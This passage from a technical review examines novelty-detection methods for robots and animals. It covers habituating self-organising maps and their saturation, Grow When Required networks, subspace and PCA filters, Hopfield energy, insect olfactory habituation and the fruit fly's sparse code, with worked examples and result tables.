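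Later tests used more complicated rhythms, such as two short flashes followed by two long ones. The temporal map recognised these most accurately, followed by K-means and then the self-organising map. Irregular timing also caused occasional errors, especially in the self-organising map, because a late sensor reading changed the contents of the window. The paper gives no error counts, so the size of these differences is unknown. K-means does not update neighbouring prototypes, yet it did at least as well as the self-organising map, which suggests that fading connections do not depend on a particular clustering method. In a ring of twelve, each input moves three prototypes, a quarter of the memory, and this may have hurt the self-organising map more than it helped.

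### Saturation

The filter works only if new stimuli activate new nodes and old stimuli keep activating the same ones. Marsland and colleagues point out that no clustering network guarantees this. A map of fixed size is certain to fail if the robot encounters enough different stimuli, because some node always wins, even if it matches the input badly. Once every connection has faded, the map is saturated, and the robot misses anything new because every input gets a low novelty value.

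This can happen quickly. If the surroundings are so varied that all 100 nodes win equally often, then according to the formula a typical connection falls below 0.4, the light-seeking robot's threshold, after about 120 readings, or 12 metres of driving. It would take about 320 readings if only the winner's connection faded. Fading other connections along with the winner's keeps the filter from flagging slightly different views of the same wall, but it also brings connections below the threshold two to three times as fast.

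Real corridors are much less varied. Plain wall accounts for most of the wins, so the rest of the map habituates less. But a map still loses sensitivity well before it is full. After three learning runs in corridor A, or about 300 readings, at least one node still had a value of 0.65. This was the highest value the filter could output for the open door, whereas a fresh node would have output 1.00.

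The filter uses the distance d only to choose the winner, not to detect a bad fit, so an input far from every prototype gets the same novelty value as one that matches the winner exactly. Marsland and colleagues describe an earlier detector by Ypma and Duin that judged novelty by the distance between the winning node and recently active parts of the map, but they objected that its results depended heavily on the choice of threshold. Miskon and colleagues combine habituation with distance, so their robot flags an input if the closest node has not habituated or is too far from the input.

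A full map can also lose what it has learned. New inputs pull existing prototypes towards them, and at a learning rate of 0.25 a few readings are enough to turn a node for one kind of doorway into a node for another. The connection does not recover when the prototype moves, so the second doorway seems as familiar as the first did. If the robot meets the first doorway again, the map matches the reading to whichever node is now closest. The robot may then raise a false alarm or stay silent, depending on how far that node's connection has faded.

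Urbanik and Gajewski (2025), in *SatSOM*, measured this kind of loss in an image classifier. They showed self-organising maps ten classes of clothing pictures, one class at a time, without returning to earlier classes. At the end, an ordinary map classified 32% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Their version, which lowers each node's learning rate as the node is used until it hardly moves, reached 77%, close to the 85% of a method that stores every training picture. On handwritten Japanese characters, the ordinary map scored 24% and theirs scored 90%.

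Urbanik and Gajewski call a node "saturated" when it has stopped learning, which is different from a whole map running out of unfamiliar nodes. Freezing well-used nodes protects old prototypes but does not make room for new ones. If every node of a novelty filter were frozen and habituated, a new object would activate a familiar node and get a low novelty value. Marsland and colleagues proposed several remedies, including a committee of maps of different sizes that vote on each input, and a network that grows.

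## A memory that grows when an input does not fit

A map of fixed size saturates because new objects eventually have to share nodes with old ones. In *A self-organising network that grows when required* (2002), Marsland, Shapiro and Nehmzow let the map add nodes. Their Grow When Required network starts with two nodes and adds another when an input fits even the closest node badly and that node has already had enough training.

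Each node stores a prototype, as in the habituating self-organising map, and a number h that shows how fresh the node is. h starts at 1 and fades according to Stanley's equation each time the node wins. The program handles each input v as follows:

1. It finds the winning node and the runner-up, the two nodes whose prototypes are closest to v.
2. It links these two nodes. If they already have a link, it resets the link's age to zero.
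3. It calculates the match, exp(−d), where d is the distance from v to the winning node. A perfect fit has a match of 1, and the match approaches 0 as the distance grows.
4. It adds a node if the match is below the insertion threshold and the winner's h is below a firing threshold. The new node goes halfway between the winner and the input and starts with h = 1. It gets links to the winner and the runner-up, which lose their link to each other.
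5. If it has not added a node, it moves the winner, and any node linked to the winner, towards the input.
6. It lowers h for the winner, and more slowly for the linked nodes.
7. It ages the winner's links, then deletes any link that has become too old and any node that has no links left.

The distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum that the habituating self-organising map used.

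The links replace the fixed grid, in which a node had the same eight neighbours whatever they represented. The growing network links the two nodes closest to an input, so neighbours represent similar things from the start.

In step 5, a prototype w moves by ε × h × (v − w), where ε is a learning rate. The factor h makes experienced nodes learn slowly. With a learning rate of 0.3, a fresh node moves 30% of the way towards an input and a fully habituated one only 1.4%. In the corridor robot's fixed map, every node moved 25% of the way, however experienced it was.

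### One input, two outcomes

If an input arrives at distance 0.2 from the winning node and the insertion threshold is 0.9, the match is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, which is below the threshold. The program's next step depends on how often the winning node has fired. The numbers below use a firing threshold and a learning rate of 0.3, following Pitonakova and Bullock (2020), *The robustness-fidelity trade-off in Grow When Required neural networks*.

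If the winner has fired once, its h is 0.74, well above the firing threshold, so the program trains it. The prototype moves by 0.3 × 0.74 × 0.2, or 0.044, and the match for the same input rises to 0.86. If the input keeps returning, the fourth round of training brings the match just above 0.9, and the network never adds another node for it.

If the winner has fired five times, its h is 0.24 and the program adds a node. Training the old prototype instead would have moved it by only 0.015, and away from the inputs it already represents. The new node is 0.1 from the input, so the match is exp(−0.1), or 0.905, and the same input now fits.

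Halving the distance replaces the match with its square root, so a single new node is enough only if the original match was at least 0.81. For an input at distance 1, the program first adds a node at distance 0.5. Five rounds of training then bring this node to within 0.18 of the input, which is still too far, so the program adds another node at a distance of about 0.09.

### Firing history as the novelty value

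The network measures novelty by the winner's h, not by the size of the mismatch. The mismatch indicates how well the map represents an input, and the program can correct a poor match in one step. In the case above, the new node raises the match from 0.82 to 0.905 after a single reading. A detector based on the match would stop responding immediately, although the robot has barely sensed the object. The new node's h is still 1 and takes several more readings to fall.

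The mismatch that remains after training also depends on the threshold the designer chooses, because the network stops adding nodes once the match is good enough. A rough wall that scatters echoes can keep producing larger mismatches than a smooth one, however often the robot passes it. The firing history avoids this problem because it records how often the robot has received similar readings.

Relying on h alone can delay an alarm or miss it entirely. When something new appears, the closest node is often an experienced one with a low h. The new node can win only from the next reading, so the alarm comes one reading late. If learning is switched off, the program adds no node and the alarm never comes. A designer can avoid both failures by also raising an alarm whenever an input meets the conditions for a new node.

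### Growing on demand in the corridor

Marsland and colleagues also tried two older growing networks on the robot's corridor inspection task. Both did badly, and the way they add nodes may explain why.

Growing Neural Gas, which Bernd Fritzke published in 1995, adds a node at fixed intervals, next to the node that has accumulated the most error. If the interval is 100 inputs, the corridor robot gains one node per 10-metre run. An open door that affects three readings is unlikely to get a node while the robot is passing it, so the readings go to a familiar node and the filter misses the door. The schedule also keeps adding nodes after the corridor has become familiar. Each new node has not yet habituated, so it can cause false alarms at a familiar spot.

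The Reduced Coulomb Energy network gives every prototype a fixed radius and stores any input that falls outside every radius as a new prototype. It reacts immediately, but it never moves a prototype. The first reading from a wall therefore represents that wall permanently, even if the reading was unusually noisy. Later readings of the same wall may then fall just outside the radius and count as new.

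Like the Reduced Coulomb Energy network, the Grow When Required network can add a node at any reading, but it first lets a young node move to a better position.

### What the insertion threshold means

An insertion threshold is easier to interpret as a distance. A match of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.105, a match of 0.99 to 0.010 and a match of 0.999 to 0.001. The network does not add a node for an input within that distance of an existing node, so a higher threshold produces a finer map. Marsland and colleagues got 6 nodes with a threshold of 0.9, 42 with 0.99 and 204 with 0.999.

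Each of these steps makes the distance ten times smaller but the network only five to seven times larger. Covering a flat area with discs a tenth as wide would take about a hundred times as many. The firing threshold is probably one reason for the slower growth, because a node has to win several times before the network can add another beside it.

The right threshold also depends on the number of sensors. On the corridor robot, an error of 0.05 in each of the 16 sonar readings puts an input at distance 0.2 from its prototype, the same as in the worked case. The match is 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 would make the network grow in response to ordinary noise. The same error in a single sensor would give a match of 0.95 and no growth. If one reading drops from 0.875 to 0 because a door has opened, the match is 0.42. With a threshold of 0.7, the network would add a node for the door but not for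 the noise, and with a threshold of 0.4 it would add one for neither.

Pitonakova and Bullock looked for good settings in simulation, running each experiment 100 times. Their robot drove around a room or along a corridor in which coloured lights stood in for features a camera might detect. After 20 training passes, a box appeared in the room or a door opened in the corridor. They wanted a network to output a novelty value of at least 0.9 near the new object in at least 90% of runs.

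Two very different designs worked. "Specialist" networks took in only the nearest few lights and had a high insertion threshold. "Generalist" networks took in many lights and had a low one. Each light contributed three numbers: its colour, distance and angle. The table gives medians for the last two columns:

| Network | Setting | Numbers per input | Insertion threshold | Nodes | Passes needed to learn |
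|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Room | 9 | 0.7 | 48.5 | 8 |
| Specialist | Corridor | 12 | 0.8 | 304.5 | 13 |
| Generalist | Room | 30 | 0.2 | 17.5 | 6 |
| Generalist | Corridor | 39 | 0.2 | 70.5 | 11 |

Much of the specialist's memory was wasted, since about 60% of its nodes in the corridor never won after training. Both designs also needed different settings in the two environments, and a designer would have to find these by trial and error.

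The fixed input size caused part of the trouble. When the robot saw fewer lights than a node had inputs for, the program filled the gaps with zeros, and the node learned the zeros too. Pitonakova and Bullock therefore built versions in which each node stores only as many lights as the robot sees when the node is created. A threshold of 0.2 then worked in both environments, and the fastest version needed a median of 1.5 passes in the room and 3 in the corridor.

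### Blood samples and ball bearings

Marsland and colleagues also tested the network on two standard datasets and compared it with a support vector machine, a method that fits a boundary around normal examples and flags whatever falls outside. The figures for the support vector machine come from Campbell and Bennett's *A Linear Programming Approach to Novelty Detection*.

The medical data consist of four blood measurements per person. Campbell and Bennett trained their detector on 100 healthy people and tested it on 27 others and on 67 people with a rare genetic disease. Their detector flagged 57 of the 67 people with the disease, and the Grow When Required network flagged 56. Each raised two false alarms.

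A difference of one patient is too small to favor either method. The false alarm rate is very uncertain, because two errors in 27 cases are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 24%. The result for the support vector machine also depends on a width setting that determines how closely the boundary follows the examples. Campbell and Bennett plotted the errors on the test cases at different widths. The figure of 57 comes from a width of 1.1. At a width of 10, the detector raised one false alarm but flagged only 29 of the 67.

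The bearing data consist of vibration recordings, each reduced to 32 numbers. Here the two detectors behaved very differently:

| Share of recordings flagged | Grow When Required | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen fault: damaged cage with four loose elements | about 95% | 28.3% |
| Unseen fault: badly worn bearing without evident damage | about 95% | 25.5% |
| Good bearings (false alarms) | 37.8% | 1.3% |

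Which detector is better depends on how common faults are and how serious a missed fault is. Suppose that 10 bearings in 1,000 have one of these faults. The Grow When Required network would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 374 good bearings. The support vector machine would flag about three of the faulty bearings and 13 good ones. For bearings in a wing flap, it may be worth checking 384 to find nearly every fault, but the network would probably be useless in a factory that has to stop a machine for every check.

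The training also differed. Marsland and colleagues report training the network on three classes of recording: good bearings, bearings with a broken outer race, and bearings with one loose element in a broken cage. Campbell and Bennett trained on good bearings alone and used the other two classes only to choose the width. A network trained to treat two faults as familiar has a different model of normality from a detector trained only on good bearings, so the table does not compare the two methods on equal terms. The table also gives only one setting for each method. A fair test would adjust both detectors to the same false alarm rate and compare how many faults they find.

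### Which way the threshold moves false alarms

Adjusting the Grow When Required network in this way requires knowing how its insertion threshold affects false alarms, but Marsland and colleagues contradict themselves on this in their 2002 paper. They write in one place that a higher threshold causes more false alarms, and in another that it causes fewer.

The node counts support the view that a larger network gives high novelty values to more familiar inputs. If the same training data are spread over 204 nodes instead of 6, each node wins one thirty-fourth as often on average. More nodes have therefore habituated little when training ends, and a familiar input that activates one of them gets a high novelty value. Longer training would reduce this effect but would not remove it if sensor noise kept creating new nodes.

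Pitonakova and Bullock found this when they added random errors to the light readings. The specialist network, with its high threshold, grew to about ten times the size of the others and often reported novelty whether or not anything new was present. In the corridor, it could learn its surroundings in time only if the errors had a standard deviation below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The networks with a threshold of 0.2 performed better. But the specialist also received fewer numbers per input, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

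Campbell and Bennett's width setting has a similar effect. When the width is very small, the boundary shrinks to a tight ring around each training example, and the detector labels every test case abnormal.

A lower threshold would therefore probably reduce the false alarm rate on the bearings below 37.8%, but also cause more missed faults. Pitonakova and Bullock call this the trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Their most noise-resistant network usually failed to detect that a familiar object had disappeared, because it matched the bare wall to walls it had learned elsewhere.

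### Later versions

Much of the later work uses the network as a memory that can keep learning rather than as a novelty detector. Ordinary neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network that adds nodes for new material and slows learning in its well-trained nodes should forget less.

Parisi, Tani and colleagues (2018), in *Lifelong Learning of Spatiotemporal Representations with Dual-Memory Recurrent Self-Organization*, tested this on videos of 50 objects in ten categories. They kept both conditions for adding a node but set the firing threshold at 0.1, so a node had to win about eight times before the network could add another beside it. Each node also stored a summary of the nodes that had won just before it, which let the network distinguish similar images by what preceded them. One network learned individual objects,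 and a second learned categories. The second added a node only if both conditions were met and the winning node predicted the wrong category.

When the system trained on all the categories together, it identified the right category in 93.9% of cases and the right object in 79.4%. When it trained on one category at a time, without returning to earlier ones, the figures fell to 85.5% and 75.9%, so growth and habituation did not entirely prevent forgetting. One reason is that h levels off just above zero, so even a fully habituated node still shifts slightly towards each input it matches best.

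Parisi and colleagues reduced the loss with replay. The network counts how often one node wins right after another. After each learning session, the program uses these counts to produce typical sequences of prototypes, and feeds them back to both networks as if they were new inputs. *Online Continual Learning on Sequences* (2020) notes that this kind of replay needs no separate store of past examples.

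Roboticists have also used the network to connect movement with perception. In *Learning to Autonomously Reach Objects with NICO and Grow-When-Required Networks* (2022), the humanoid robot NICO learns to control its gaze and its arm separately. Its networks associate head movements with the resulting changes in the camera image, and arm motor commands with the sensed position of the hand. A final stage links gaze and arm control so that the robot can reach for what it looks at.

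*ATLAS* (Lawlor and Brown, 2026) uses the network as a map for an agent that learns by trial and error to find a goal in a simulated maze. This version adds a node whenever the match is below the insertion threshold, which is set at 0.7 or 0.8 depending on the environment. It never moves or deletes nodes. It also has no firing threshold, because that threshold gave training a chance to improve the match, and here the nodes are not trained. Each link points from one place to another that the agent reached from it.

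When Lawlor and Brown moved the goal, the agent found it again after a few thousand steps of exploration, because its map of the maze was still valid. In a second environment, a locked room opened while the goal was elsewhere. Once the goal was back in its original place, the agent took the shorter route through that room. The competing learning methods did not learn even the initial task in the time allowed, so the experiments do not show whether ATLAS forgets less than those methods.

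With the standard mechanisms restored, the agent did not reliably reach the goal, even before the goal had moved. Training had pulled some nodes into walls, where the agent could not go. A novelty filter can still work when a prototype shifts slightly, but route planning requires every node to be a place the agent can reach. The test restored moving nodes, the deletion of old links and two-way links together, so it does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

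ATLAS's rule for adding nodes is close to that of the Reduced Coulomb Energy network, which did badly in the real corridor. ATLAS worked adequately with fixed nodes in a simulator, where sonar noise does not affect the agent's position.

The standard network follows gradual change well but is fragile under noise, according to Aghelias, Girau and Frezza-Buet (2026) in *General Continual Unsupervised Learning with Augmented Vector Quantization*. They add a separate out-of-distribution detector that scores every input. A high average score over recent inputs indicates that the surroundings have changed. The program also records how often each node has won in each setting. When the agent leaves a familiar setting, the program deletes nodes that have rarely won in any setting, since these probably represent noise or conditions that no longer exist.

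Aghelias and colleagues tested this on points drawn from three slowly moving discs, with random points scattered around them. The active disc changed every 10,000 points. They compared the network's average error with that of K-means clustering, which received a noise-free sample of the current disc and the same number of prototypes. A score of 1 means the network did as well as K-means. The network scored around 0.8, with brief drops at each change, compared with about 0.9 for a standard Grow When Required network on data without noise or change. The test used two-dimensional points, but a robot's readings have many more dimensions.

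Choosing the insertion threshold also remains a problem. Parisi and colleagues used 0.3 for their network of individual objects and 0.001 for their network of categories, far below the values that worked for ATLAS. Related networks based on adaptive resonance theory have a similar setting called the vigilance parameter. In *A Parameter-free Adaptive Resonance Theory-based Topological Clustering Algorithm Capable of Continual Learning*, Masuyama, Takebayashi and colleagues (2026) note that this parameter and the age at which the program deletes links both strongly affect the resulting clusters. They propose a network that needs no parameters set by hand.

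## Background subtraction and sparse codes as memories of the familiar

The growing network stores separate prototypes, so it needs a threshold for how close an input must be to one of them to count as familiar. Kohonen's novelty filter stores the directions in which familiar inputs lie instead of prototypes, and treats every combination of those directions as familiar.

### What is left after subtraction

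Suppose a robot has three sensors, the readings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are familiar, and the robot now receives (2, 1, 0.5). The filter finds the combination of familiar readings closest to the new one. Two of the first plus one of the second make (2, 1, 0). Subtracting this from the new reading leaves (0, 0, 0.5), so the third sensor has picked up something that no familiar reading contains. The length of the remainder, 0.5, measures how new the input is.

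Familiar inputs usually overlap, and the filter removes the overlap before it stores anything. If (1, 0, 0) is familiar and (1, 1, 0) arrives, the remainder is (0, 1, 0). The filter scales this remainder to length 1 and stores it as a new direction u. For any later input x, the remainder is

r = x − Σ (u·x) u

where the sum runs over the stored directions.

The filter ignores how strong a familiar input is. A reading of (200, 0, 0) leaves no remainder, although it would be far from every node of a clustering network. The filter also accepts new combinations of familiar inputs, such as two lamps lit together when the robot has only seen them lit one at a time. This helps if the robot needs to recognise the lamps, but not if it needs to notice that both are on.

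Three sensors allow only three independent directions, so once the filter has stored three, every possible input is familiar. The corridor robot's 16 sonar readings would allow 16 directions, but noise would soon fill them. Sixteen noisy scans of one wall would almost certainly point in 16 slightly different directions, and once the filter had stored them all, an open door would leave no remainder. A practical filter therefore has to ignore small remainders.

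### Incremental principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. A few of these directions are often enough to reproduce the data closely. The standard method needs all the data at once, but in 2002 Matej Artač and colleagues published a version that learns from one input at a time. In *Automated Exploration and Inspection*, Vieira Neto and Nehmzow used this version as a novelty filter for a robot's camera.

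The program stores an average input, a set of principal directions, and a compressed copy of each input it has learned. It handles a new input as follows:

1. It subtracts the average and projects the result onto the principal directions.
2. It rebuilds the input from this projection and the average.
3. It measures the reconstruction error, which is the length of the difference between the input and the rebuilt version.
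4. If the error exceeds 0.2, it flags the input as new and adds the difference as another direction. It then recalculates the average and the directions from the compressed copies.
5. During this recalculation, it drops any direction with less than 1% of the variance of the strongest one.

If the error is 0.2 or less, the program changes nothing. Some out-of-distribution detectors also score inputs by reconstruction error, usually with a frozen model.

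Subtracting the average changes the result in the three-sensor example. After (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the average is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the only direction in which the readings vary is along the line between them. The closest point on that line to (2, 1, 0.5) is (1, 0, 0), so the remainder is (1, 1, 0.5), three times as long as Kohonen's remainder. If the robot also learns the reading (0, 0, 0), the line becomes a plane and the remainder shrinks to (0, 0, 0.5).

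The growing network's response to a repeated input fades gradually, but this program learns a new input in one step. If the same input comes again immediately, its error is near zero unless step 5 has dropped its direction. Incremental analysis also has no spontaneous recovery, because time alone never removes a direction.

### Inspecting with a camera

Even a small colour image of 152 by 120 pixels contains 54,720 numbers, and comparing whole images would fail whenever the robot's viewpoint shifted slightly. Vieira Neto and Nehmzow, in *Real-time Automated Visual Inspection using Mobile Robots*, therefore used a model of visual attention to pick out nine small patches of each image.

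The attention program makes separate maps of brightness, colour contrast and edge orientation. In each map, it compares every point with its wider surroundings and gives high scores to points that stand out. It then combines the maps and selects nine points, starting with the highest score and blocking out a circle around each point before selecting the next. Each point becomes the centre of a patch of 24 by 24 pixels. Together the patches cover at most 28% of the image, so the filter misses any new object outside them.

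In this study, the program reduced each patch to four numbers describing its colours and contrast, and passed them to a growing network. The robot learned an empty arena with cardboard walls in five loops. The experimenters then switched learning off and placed an orange ball in one corner. The novelty value rose near the ball on each of the next five loops, whereas a filter that was still learning would have got used to it. After letting the robot learn the ball, they added a grey box, which the filter flagged even though reflections on the floor had similar colours.

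The comparison with incremental analysis used raw patches of 1,728 numbers each (24 × 24 pixels in three colours). Both filters processed the same recorded images from the arena and from a corridor at the University of Essex. Vieira Neto and Nehmzow marked the new object by hand in every image and counted a patch as new if the object filled at least 10% of it. The table gives Cramér's V, which measures how closely a filter's verdicts agree with these labels, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement:

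| Learned beforehand | New object | Growing network | Incremental analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty arena | Orange ball | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Empty arena | Grey box | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Arena with ball | Grey box, elsewhere | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Arena with ball | Grey box, in the ball's place | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Arena with box | Orange ball, elsewhere | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Arena with box | Orange ball, in the box's place | 0.92 | 0.83 |
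| Empty corridor | Black rubbish bag | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Empty corridor | Dark brown bin | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Empty corridor | Yellow board | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Incremental analysis scored higher in six of the nine tests and averaged 0.78, against 0.75 for the other filter. Vieira Neto and Nehmzow call it slightly better overall, but if the two filters were equally good, it would still score higher in at least six of nine tests about a quarter of the time. The object used affected the scores more than the filter did. Both filters did worse with the grey box than with the ball, and worse in the corridor than in most of the arena tests.

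The filters would be more useful for inspection than their scores indicate, because the scores count every patch separately. One flagged patch is enough to find an object, and an operator could ignore alarms that do not persist from one image to the next.

The growing network was about twice as fast as incremental analysis and needed much less memory. For the empty arena, it stored 4 prototypes, or 6,912 numbers. Incremental analysis stored about 60,000 numbers, made up of 35 small compressed patches and up to 33 directions of 1,728 numbers each. However, incremental analysis lets an operator rebuild the learned patches and see what the robot treats as familiar, while the growing network's prototypes were blurred averages.

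Vieira Neto and Nehmzow also raised the growing network's insertion threshold until it stored about as many patches as its rival. It then missed less but raised far more false alarms. They attribute this to the way distance adds up over many values. An error of 0.01 in each of 1,728 values gives a distance of 0.42, which reduces the match to 0.66. Reconstruction error adds up random errors in almost the same way. Incremental analysis does better when a variation recurs, such as when a patch is often slightly off-centre, because it can learn a direction for that variation.

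### Familiarity as low energy

In 2002 Crook, Marsland, Hayes and Nehmzow compared the growing network with a novelty filter based on a Hopfield network, which stores all its patterns in one set of connections. Each pattern consists of N values of +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the network adds xᵢxⱼ/N to the connection wᵢⱼ between every pair of units i and j. Researchers usually use such a network to recall a whole pattern from part of it, but a novelty filter only needs the energy of the input:

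E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

The sum runs over all i ≠ j. For a stored pattern, the terms it contributed all have the same sign and lower the energy by about N/2. For an unrelated pattern, positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so its energy is close to zero. The filter flags any input with an energy above, say, −N/4.

A network can recognize many more patterns as familiar than it can recall. If it has stored P random patterns, interference between them gives the energies a standard deviation of about √(P/2). With 100 units and 100 patterns, the standard deviation is about 7, while familiar inputs have energies of about −50 and new ones about 0, so the filter rarely misclassifies them. It could store about 230 patterns before its error rate reached 1%, whereas the same network can recall only about 14.

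This filter has a fixed size, unlike the growing network, and takes the same time to judge an input however much it has learned. But the figure of 230 assumes that the patterns are unrelated. A robot's successive views of a corridor are very similar, so they repeatedly strengthen the same connections, and anything that resembles a corridor soon has a low energy.

### Subtracting a constant smell

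Insects face a problem like the camera robot's when a faint new smell arrives on top of a strong familiar one. A fruit fly has about 50 types of smell receptor, so an odour reaches its brain as a list of about 50 numbers. *Habituation as a Neural Algorithm for Online Odor Discrimination* (Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha, 2020) describes a habituation algorithm derived from the fly's neural circuits. Inhibitory neurons form a temporary negative image of a constant odour, and the circuit subtracts that odour from whatever arrives.

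If s is the input and w the inhibitory memory, the response is y = s − w. Bourassa, François and colleagues (2025), in *Manifold learning for olfactory habituation to strongly fluctuating backgrounds*, write the learning rule as

dw/dt = α(s − w) − βw

The memory moves towards the current input at rate α and decays at rate β. Under a constant odour, it settles at α/(α + β) of the input. In the simulations, β is a fifth of α, so subtracting the memory leaves a sixth of the odour.

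This rule is the leaky memory of the minimal model, with one memory for each receptor type. It is linear, yet the response to repeated pulses of odour declines. The proof that linear systems cannot habituate does not apply, because the response y becomes negative when the odour stops. A real circuit has to cut the response off at zero, which makes the circuit nonlinear.

An example with three receptor types shows the advantage of subtraction. Suppose the background odour is (4, 2, 0), so the memory settles at (3.33, 1.67, 0). If a new odour (0, 1, 2) joins the background, the input is (4, 3, 2) and the response is (0.67, 1.33, 2). The new odour dominates the response. If the circuit instead weakened each channel in proportion, as a fading connection does, it would also suppress the new odour's signal in the second channel.

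Recordings from insects fit this account only in part. *Temporally specific engagement of distinct neuronal circuits regulating olfactory habituation in Drosophila* (Semelidou, Acevedo and Skoulakis, 2018) reports that habituation to brief odours depended on a different group of inhibitory neurons. The inhibitory neurons of the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell in the insect brain, instead helped maintain the response at the start.

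In *Novelty detection in early olfactory processing of the honey bee, Apis mellifera*, Lei, Haney and colleagues (2022) recorded from the antennal lobes of 19 bees before and after making an odour familiar. The average response to a new odour rose significantly, while the response to the familiar one fell, but not significantly. Subtracting a memory of the familiar odour would explain a fall in the response to it, but cannot explain the rise in the response to the new one.

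### When the background fluctuates

Outdoors, smells arrive in whiffs, some as short as 10 milliseconds, with clean air in between, so a memory of the average is a poor estimate of the background at any given moment. If the background odour in the example doubles to (8, 4, 0), subtracting the memory leaves (4.67, 2.33, 0), a stronger response than the odour produced when it was new. In Bourassa and colleagues' simulations of turbulent air, subtracting the average made new odours barely easier to recognise than they were without habituation.

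Changes in concentration make an odour stronger or weaker but do not change the proportions between the responses of different receptor types, so each odour varies along a line. A mixture of six odours therefore stays within a six-dimensional subspace however much each one fluctuates. Bourassa and colleagues propose that the circuit learns this subspace and subtracts the part of the input that lies in it. This is Kohonen's filter, except that the circuit has to learn the directions gradually, from odours it never receives separately.

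The obvious alternative is to predict the background from its recent past and subtract the prediction. Bourassa and colleagues worked out the best possible error of each method in a simplified case. The background odours vary independently around zero and have no receptor responses in common, and new odours can point in any direction. If new odours vary as much in concentration as the background, the errors per background odour are

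prediction: σ²(1 − e^(−2/τ))

subspace: σ²/(1 + N)

Here σ² is the variance of the background concentration, τ is the number of time steps over which the concentration stays similar, and N is the number of receptor types.

Prediction works if the background changes slowly, because the last reading is then close to the next one. The subspace method does not depend on timing. Its error comes from the part of the new odour that lies in the background subspace, which the method removes along with the background. This part is likely to be smaller when there are more receptor types.

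With a fly's 50 receptor types, the formulas give prediction and the subspace method equal errors when τ is about 101. If τ is 10, prediction's error is about nine times as large. Bourassa and colleagues estimate that τ is below 100 in typical turbulent air, with time steps of 30 to 60 milliseconds, so the subspace method should have the smaller error even in flies. With a mouse's 1,000 receptor types, the errors would be equal only at a τ of about 2,000.

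They then simulated networks that learn the subspace with rules that real neurons could plausibly follow. One rule is a form of incremental principal component analysis. The other, called IBCM, makes each inhibitory neuron respond to a single background odour. With either rule, the network learned in about half an hour of simulated time and brought the response to a mixture about three times closer to the response to the new odour alone.

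Neither network reached the theoretical optimum. Both remove all of the new odour's overlap with the background, so a new odour that closely resembles the background is hard to detect. The optimal filter keeps some of this overlap, but it uses statistics about new odours that no animal could know in advance. The model also assumes that the signals from different odours simply add up, which is only roughly true of real receptors.

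### The fruit fly's sparse code

A later stage of the fly's brain stores familiar odours in another way. Signals from the 50 receptor types spread to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which adds up about six randomly chosen signals. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5%, leaving about 100 active cells as the odour's tag. Similar odours have overlapping tags, while two unrelated odours share about five cells by chance.

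Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues, in *A neural data structure for novelty detection*, modelled an output neuron that Hattori and colleagues had found to respond to new odours. It receives signals from only 350 of the Kenyon cells, about 20 of which are active for any one odour. Each connection has a weight w that starts at 1. After every odour, the weights change as follows:

- if the cell was active, w becomes w × δ, with δ below 1
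- if the cell was inactive, w becomes w + ε, with ε small

The odour's novelty is the average weight of its active cells. If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, three presentations reduce an odour's novelty from 1 to 0.125. An odour that shares half its cells with the first then has a novelty of about 0.56, although the fly has never smelled it. If 38 unrelated odours follow, the first odour's novelty recovers only to about 0.26 on average. It would reach about 0.5 if none of them shared a cell with it, but each new odour shares about one active cell with the first on average and halves that cell's weight. As written, the rule lets unused weights grow past 1, so a program should cap them.

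Suen and Navlakha (2022), in *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems*, explain why weights should decay multiplicatively and recover additively. A familiar odour should lose its novelty within a few presentations, so that the fly stops attending to it, and regain it slowly, so that the odour does not soon seem new again. Computers use the same combination to share internet capacity, adding a little to their sending rate when data arrive and halving it when data are lost. Halving shrinks the difference between two rates and adding a constant preserves it, so the rates converge. Suen and Navlakha argue that a random sequence of odours evens out the fly's weights in the same way.

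Without recovery, the memory would fill up quickly. If each odour permanently set 20 of the 350 weights to zero, an entirely new odour would score below 0.4 after 16 unrelated ones. In this model, the weights recover only when the fly smells something else, so there is no spontaneous recovery in clean air.

Dasgupta and colleagues compared the model with Hattori's recordings, in which a fly smelled one odour repeatedly and then another. The real neuron responded less to the second odour when the two odours shared more Kenyon cells in the model. The correlation was −0.94, from a small number of odour pairs.

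They also tested the code as a general-purpose novelty detector. Engineers often use a Bloom filter to check whether an item has occurred before. It sets a few bits in a list for each item and checks the same bits later. The fly's code can recognise near matches because similar inputs activate many of the same cells, whereas an ordinary Bloom filter cannot because it scatters similar items at random.

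For each test item, Dasgupta and colleagues defined the true novelty as the distance to the nearest stored item. The table shows how well each filter's output correlated with it on three of the five datasets. "Earlier filter" is a previous Bloom filter designed to recognise near matches:

| Data | Fly's code | Earlier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly odour responses | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Monkey neurons' responses to faces | 0.51 | 0.40 |
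| Image features | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Bloom filter's correlations were close to zero. The fly's code did at least as well as both alternatives on all five datasets, but a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation in true novelty. The tests set δ and ε to zero, so they evaluated the sparse code without gradual decay and recovery.

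## How fast to habituate and when to forget

A patrolling robot might pass a new chair on every lap and get three readings of it each time. With the Manchester time constant of τ = 3.33 and an alarm threshold of 0.4, the filter flags the chair on the first lap and stops flagging it during the second, so an operator may miss the alarm. With a τ ten times larger, the filter keeps flagging the chair until the eleventh lap, and the operator will soon ignore the alarm.

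Marsland and colleagues chose a small τ so the robot would learn quickly, but they did not derive the value from the robot's task. Researchers who study habituation in animals and infants have tried to derive the best rate from the purpose of the response.

### Responding to the probability of danger

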